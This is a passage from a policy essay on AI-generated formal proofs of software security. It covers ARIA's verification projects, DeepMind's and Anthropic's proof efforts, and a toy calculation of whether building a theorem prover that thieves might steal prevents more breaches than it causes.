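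At 11 person-years per 10,000 lines, a million-line program would take 1,100 person-years to verify. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate that fewer than 5,000 people in the world were experts in such methods. Together they could have verified about 4.5 million lines a year at that rate. Fisher and colleagues therefore advised against verifying most code. They also advised against verifying existing programs, because experts first have to work out what the code is supposed to do.

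AI has changed this quickly. ARIA's call cites a 2025 test in which general models had to write verified programs from 12,504 formal specifications. They succeeded on 82% in Dafny, a language designed for verification, but on only 27% in Lean. By late 2026, AI companies were verifying existing programs in the compiled form that computers run. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that Claude's proofs about 123 open-source libraries came to 180 million lines. That is 375 times as long as the seL4 proof.

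In November, Google DeepMind proved security properties of software from Signal, the messaging app. One of the properties is that someone who steals a user's current keys still cannot read older messages. DeepMind's system, AlphaProof Code, has one AI agent that writes specifications with human guidance and a team of agents that write proofs on their own. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports about 6.5 million lines of Lean. The company's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives "over three million", which may count only part of the work.

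The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which state the security properties and describe how the processor works. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out that the proofs cover a test program for one-to-one sessions and messages, not all of Signal's library.

Smaller organisations can do this kind of work too. The security firm Trail of Bits spent six months having AI agents build tools to examine Miden, a new system for running programs. Dahlgren (2026), in *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI*, reports 95 machine-checked proofs about Miden's core library. The tools also found a flaw that would have let an attacker forge signatures and steal users' money.

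Line counts are a poor measure of what these projects achieved, because AI-written proofs may be longer than handwritten ones, and a proof that a program never crashes establishes much less than the seL4 proof, which covers everything the kernel does. But writing the proof by hand, the main work in 2009, no longer seems to be the obstacle for software of this size. People still have to decide what to prove and check that the specification expresses it.

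### ARIA's eight cybersecurity projects

ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects to find out whether AI can make such proofs practical for important software and hardware. Their targets include code on millions of Android devices and systems that contain AI agents.

Under the call, teams would have two to four people and up to £200,000 of computing per eight-week cycle. A team would spend six weeks building and verifying something. An independent Red Team that had been able to watch the work would then attack it for a week. In the last week, everyone would review the results and the team would pick its next target. Four people working for six weeks is about half a person-year, so ARIA is betting that AI can fit a job that once took many years into a single cycle.

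The call set the start for September 2026 and the end for November 2027 at the latest. The attacks should make the results more informative than a count of proofs, because they can reveal gaps in the specifications. However, a week is short compared with the months a real attacker could take.

### Unverified code and slow repairs

Even after these advances, most software has no proofs. Its defenders depend on finding and repairing flaws one at a time, and repairs lag behind discoveries.

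Ammann (2026), in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, explains that better tools for finding bugs help attackers and defenders about equally, but defenders also have to install the repairs. Operators of old systems, or of systems that must never stop, may wait months for a chance to do so. There is already a backlog of uninstalled repairs, a gap Ammann calls "attacker time". Each repair also closes only one hole, and nobody knows how many remain.

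A proof rules out flaws that nobody has found yet, but operators still have to install the verified version. A water company that takes a year to install a small patch is unlikely to replace its pump software any faster.

### A toy calculation

A simple calculation can show which facts matter most. The numbers are made up for illustration.

Suppose a country depends on 1,000 equally important software components. Without the prover, attackers breach each one with a probability of 1% in a given year, so the expected number of breaches is 10. With a stolen prover, they breach each unverified component with a probability of 3%. They never breach a verified one. If the prover's owner has verified 600 components before the theft, 400 remain exposed:

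400 × 3% = 12 breaches

The country is slightly worse off than if nobody had built the prover. If the prover had stayed safe, the expected number would have been 400 × 1% = 4.

Let r0 be the probability of a breach without the prover, r1 the probability with a stolen prover, and v the share of components that the owner has verified. The benefit and the harm are equal when:

(1 − v) × r1 = r0

v = 1 − r0/r1 = 1 − 1/3 = 2/3

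If theft is certain, the owner has to verify two thirds of the components to break even. If the probability of theft is 20%, the average risk to an unverified component is 0.2 × 3% + 0.8 × 1% = 1.4%, and the break-even share falls to about 29% (1 − 1/1.4).

Attackers may also have other AI models that are nearly as good. If these already give them a 2.5% chance of breaching each component, a stolen prover adds only half a percentage point, and the break-even share is much lower:

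| Risk without the prover | Probability of theft | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 67% |
| 1% | 20% | 29% |
| 2.5% | 100% | 17% |
| 2.5% | 20% | 4% |

The figures in the table are averages. With 600 components verified and a 20% probability of theft, the expected number of breaches is 5.6, but the actual number would be about 4 if the model is not stolen and about 12 if it is. People who care most about avoiding the worse outcome would want more components verified than the table suggests.

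### If attackers move to unverified software

The least realistic assumption is that attackers ignore the proofs when they choose their targets. Suppose instead that they have a fixed amount of effort, and that the risk to each component is proportional to the effort they spend on it. When the owner verifies 600 components, the attackers move all their effort to the other 400. Each of these now gets 2.5 times as much, so with a stolen prover the risk rises from 3% to 7.5%:

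400 × 7.5% = 30 breaches

If the owner had verified nothing, there would also be 400 × 2.5% = 10 breaches even without a theft, just as there were before anyone built the prover. The proofs would therefore have left the total unchanged and only affected who suffers the breaches.

In reality some effort would not move, because some attackers want one particular hospital or bank. If a share s of the freed effort moves, the break-even share becomes:

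v = (1 − r0/r1) / (1 − s)

With the original figures and s at 20%, the owner has to verify 83% of the components to break even. Once s passes one third, the formula gives more than 100%, so even verifying all of the software would not make up for a theft that is certain to happen. If attackers already reach 2.5% by other means, the owner can break even by verifying 33% of the components, even when half of the effort moves (s = 50%).

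The formula is probably too pessimistic. Attackers tend to try the easiest flaws first, so extra effort on the same 400 components would bring fewer and fewer breaches.

### Other assumptions in the calculation

Some components matter more than others. If 100 of the 1,000 account for 70% of the possible harm, the owner can verify just those. A stolen prover then triples the remaining 30%, bringing the total to 90% of the original harm, so verifying a tenth of the components reduces total harm even if theft is certain. Attackers who switch to unverified components also find less valuable targets. On the HACMS helicopter, for example, verifying a small kernel meant that the loss of the camera did little damage.

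Verified components can also be breached. ARIA estimates that only 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks comes from "pure cyber", meaning attacks that work entirely by sending data to a computer. The rest comes from other attacks, such as tricking people into giving away passwords. If we assume that 35% of breaches are pure cyber, proofs can remove 0.35 percentage points of the original 1% risk, leaving 0.65. If theft is certain, the break-even share then rises from 67% to 85%. If the stolen model is a general one that also writes convincing messages to employees, it could push the remaining risk above 1%, in which case no amount of verification would make up for the theft.

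The prover can also protect unverified software by finding flaws for people to repair. Anthropic reports that Claude, while proving properties of the 123 libraries, found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. If such repairs reduced the risk after a theft from 3% to 2%, the break-even share would fall to 50%. The backlog of repairs suggests that the reduction in risk would be slow.

Finally, the calculation includes only breaches. If a general model helps someone make a weapon, no number of verified pump controllers would offset the harm.

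### Build the prover and guard it

ARIA's cancelled organisation was the clearest attempt to build a prover and keep it closed. The case for doing so needs three premises:

1. The prover will find valuable proofs that people could not get from other models.
2. Its owner can keep it closed until the proofs are in use.
3. The people who run important software will install what it verifies.

Premise 1 has become weaker as general models have improved, which is largely why ARIA gave up the plan. The most obvious objection is to premise 2, since even the leading AI companies cannot yet keep out the most capable states. But the owner doesn't need perfect security. In the toy example with 600 verified components, building the prover is worthwhile if the probability of theft is below 75%. With only 100 verified, that limit drops to about 6%.

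This makes premise 3 at least as important as the guards. An owner with mediocre security and many customers may do more good than one with excellent security whose proofs nobody uses. The repair backlog is a reason to doubt that customers will act quickly.

### Assume it will spread, and harden infrastructure first

Steve Omohundro, who worked with Max Tegmark on proof-carrying hardware, expects powerful AI to reach malicious people whatever its developers do. Protection therefore has to be built into the things an attacker would need to break into or use, such as power stations, chips and DNA synthesis machines.

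ARIA's current programme rests on a similar view. In the call, the agency argues that defenders can win in pure cyber, because an attacker needs the software to do something its designers did not intend. If a proof confines the software to its specification, attackers have no unintended behaviour left to find. Ammann compares the task with the work before 2000, when thousands of teams repaired software that could not handle the new date.

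The comparison with the millennium bug also shows why this approach is difficult. Everyone knew the bug's date and roughly what to look for. Ammann acknowledges that the date is uncertain this time, and attackers will adapt to whatever defenders do. Replacing hardware takes years even when its owners agree.

Hardening also requires a strong prover, which someone has to build and guard while the work continues. Defenders can avoid some of that risk by using existing general models, as ARIA's teams may do. But that works only for proofs those models can produce, and attackers can use many of the same models to look for flaws in the meantime.

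### Treat the marginal risk as small

Marginal risk is the harm that a lost model adds beyond what attackers could already do with other tools. In the toy example it is:

1,000 × (1 − v) × (r1 − r0)

With 600 components verified, a theft adds 8 breaches if attackers start from a breach rate of 1%, but only 2 if they start from 2.5%. People who consider the marginal risk small believe that general models can already find serious flaws, that attackers can get these models, and that a stolen prover would add little.

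There is strong evidence that AI models can find software flaws that people have missed. ARIA's call mentions a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that went unnoticed for 27 years until Claude Mythos Preview found it. It is less certain that attackers can use a model that good, because the strongest models are closed and have safeguards, and open-weight models are six or seven months behind in cybersecurity. Theft would therefore add almost no risk for a small prover like Goedel-Prover-V2, and the most for a new general model that its developer has not yet released.

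The argument also has a problem when many developers use it. Suppose the risk to a component starts at 1%, and five companies each lose a model in turn, with each loss adding 0.4 percentage points. Each company can point out that its own model added little to what attackers already had, but together the losses have raised the risk to 3%.

Other models also reduce the prover's benefit, because defenders can use them. If defenders would have verified half of the components anyway, and attackers already reach 2.5%, there would be 12.5 breaches without the new prover. If the prover were certain to be stolen, the owner would need about 58% of components verified to return to 12.5 breaches, so the prover has to add more than eight percentage points to what others would have verified. A company cannot fairly compare the prover's full benefit with only the marginal risk from the prover.

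### Restrict its spread

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, treats advanced AI much as governments treat nuclear technology. Under its plan, major states would deter each other from seeking a decisive lead in AI by threatening to sabotage any project that tried to gain one. Rogue actors such as terrorists are harder to deter, so for them the plan relies on controlling advanced chips, securing model weights and building safeguards into models.

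Applied to provers, this argument assumes that a lost prover would make rogue actors much more dangerous, that governments can keep provers from them, and that doing so would not hinder defenders too much. The first assumption is plausible for a leading general model. An extortion gang that lacks a state's experts and secret stock of software flaws would gain more from such a model than a state would.

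The second premise is harder to defend. Weights and proofs are files, so governments can't count them the way they count chips. A state that steals a prover may also pass it on or publish it, so keeping it from criminals depends partly on keeping it from states. Chinese companies also release strong open-weight models, which American export rules can't stop. Restrictions might still delay the least capable attackers by some months, which is useful if defenders use that time to install verified software.

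Restrictions on theorem provers could also keep them from defenders. A ban on releasing weights does little harm to an operator who only needs proofs, but a ban on all access would leave hospitals and small companies waiting for someone else to verify their programs.

### Doubt that proofs reach the main threats

Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that people expect far too much from proofs. The argument goes roughly like this:

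1. A proof is about symbols, so it applies to the world only as far as the world model is accurate.
2. The most serious threats from AI involve living bodies, societies and other systems too complicated to model accurately.
3. AI is unlikely to give us such models before the threats arrive.

If this is right, a prover adds danger and offers little protection. The first premise is true, and Dalrymple and colleagues accept it. The second is convincing for biology, because disease is hard to model.

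Saxe (2026) extends the doubt to software in *Even superintelligent AI can't just fix all the security bugs*. Suppose a hospital lets doctors see certain records, and its program also shows them to nurses. Whether this is a bug depends on a rule that may not be written down, so a prover cannot tell from the code. Saxe also imagines a program that spreads across the internet without needing any software flaw. It would persuade people to hand over their passwords and card details, then use them to pay for more computers.

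Even so, the objection applies more to some kinds of proof than to others. The seL4 theorem involved no model of people or society, and it held against hackers who already controlled part of the machine. Omohundro's list of approved DNA sequences also needs no model of disease, although a committee has to judge the sequences. Dickson's argument is a good reason not to count on proofs against manipulation or new pathogens, but a much weaker reason to leave kernels and encryption libraries unverified. Saxe himself wants defenders to fix as many bugs as possible.

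### Why the order matters

The toy calculation assumed that the owner had finished verifying before the theft. In practice, a thief can copy a model in hours, while proofs take months or years to reach the systems they protect.

Suppose the owner verifies 25 components a month and reaches 600 after two years. On average, 700 components are unverified during that time. The number of breaches over the two years depends heavily on when the theft happens:

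| What happens | Expected breaches in two years |
|---|---|
| Nobody builds the prover | 1,000 × 1% × 2 = 20 |
| Thieves steal it on the first day | 700 × 3% × 2 = 42 |
| Thieves steal it at the end of the two years | 700 × 1% × 2 = 14 |

Keeping the prover safe for two years prevents 28 breaches, even though thieves eventually steal it. If the owner keeps verifying components until 900 are done, there are 3 breaches a year after the theft, compared with 10 a year if nobody had built the prover.

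Open-weight models catch up within months, so two years of secrecy is optimistic. At 25 components a month, an owner with a seven-month lead can cover 175, or 17.5%. This is just above the break-even share if attackers already reach 2.5% by other means, but far below the two thirds needed if they reach only 1%. An owner with so little time should begin with components that protect many others and that operators can install quickly. For example, an encryption library that updates itself on millions of phones is a better place to start than pump software that an engineer has to replace at each site.

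If the owner keeps the weights closed and later finds that the marginal risk is small, it can still release them, with some delay for defenders. If it releases them first and the risk turns out to be large, it cannot recall the copies. The same applies to a detailed world model or a list of counterexamples. This is a reason to release finished proofs early and weights late. But waiting also leaves hospitals and water companies running unverified software, and other developers may meanwhile release a model that can find its flaws.
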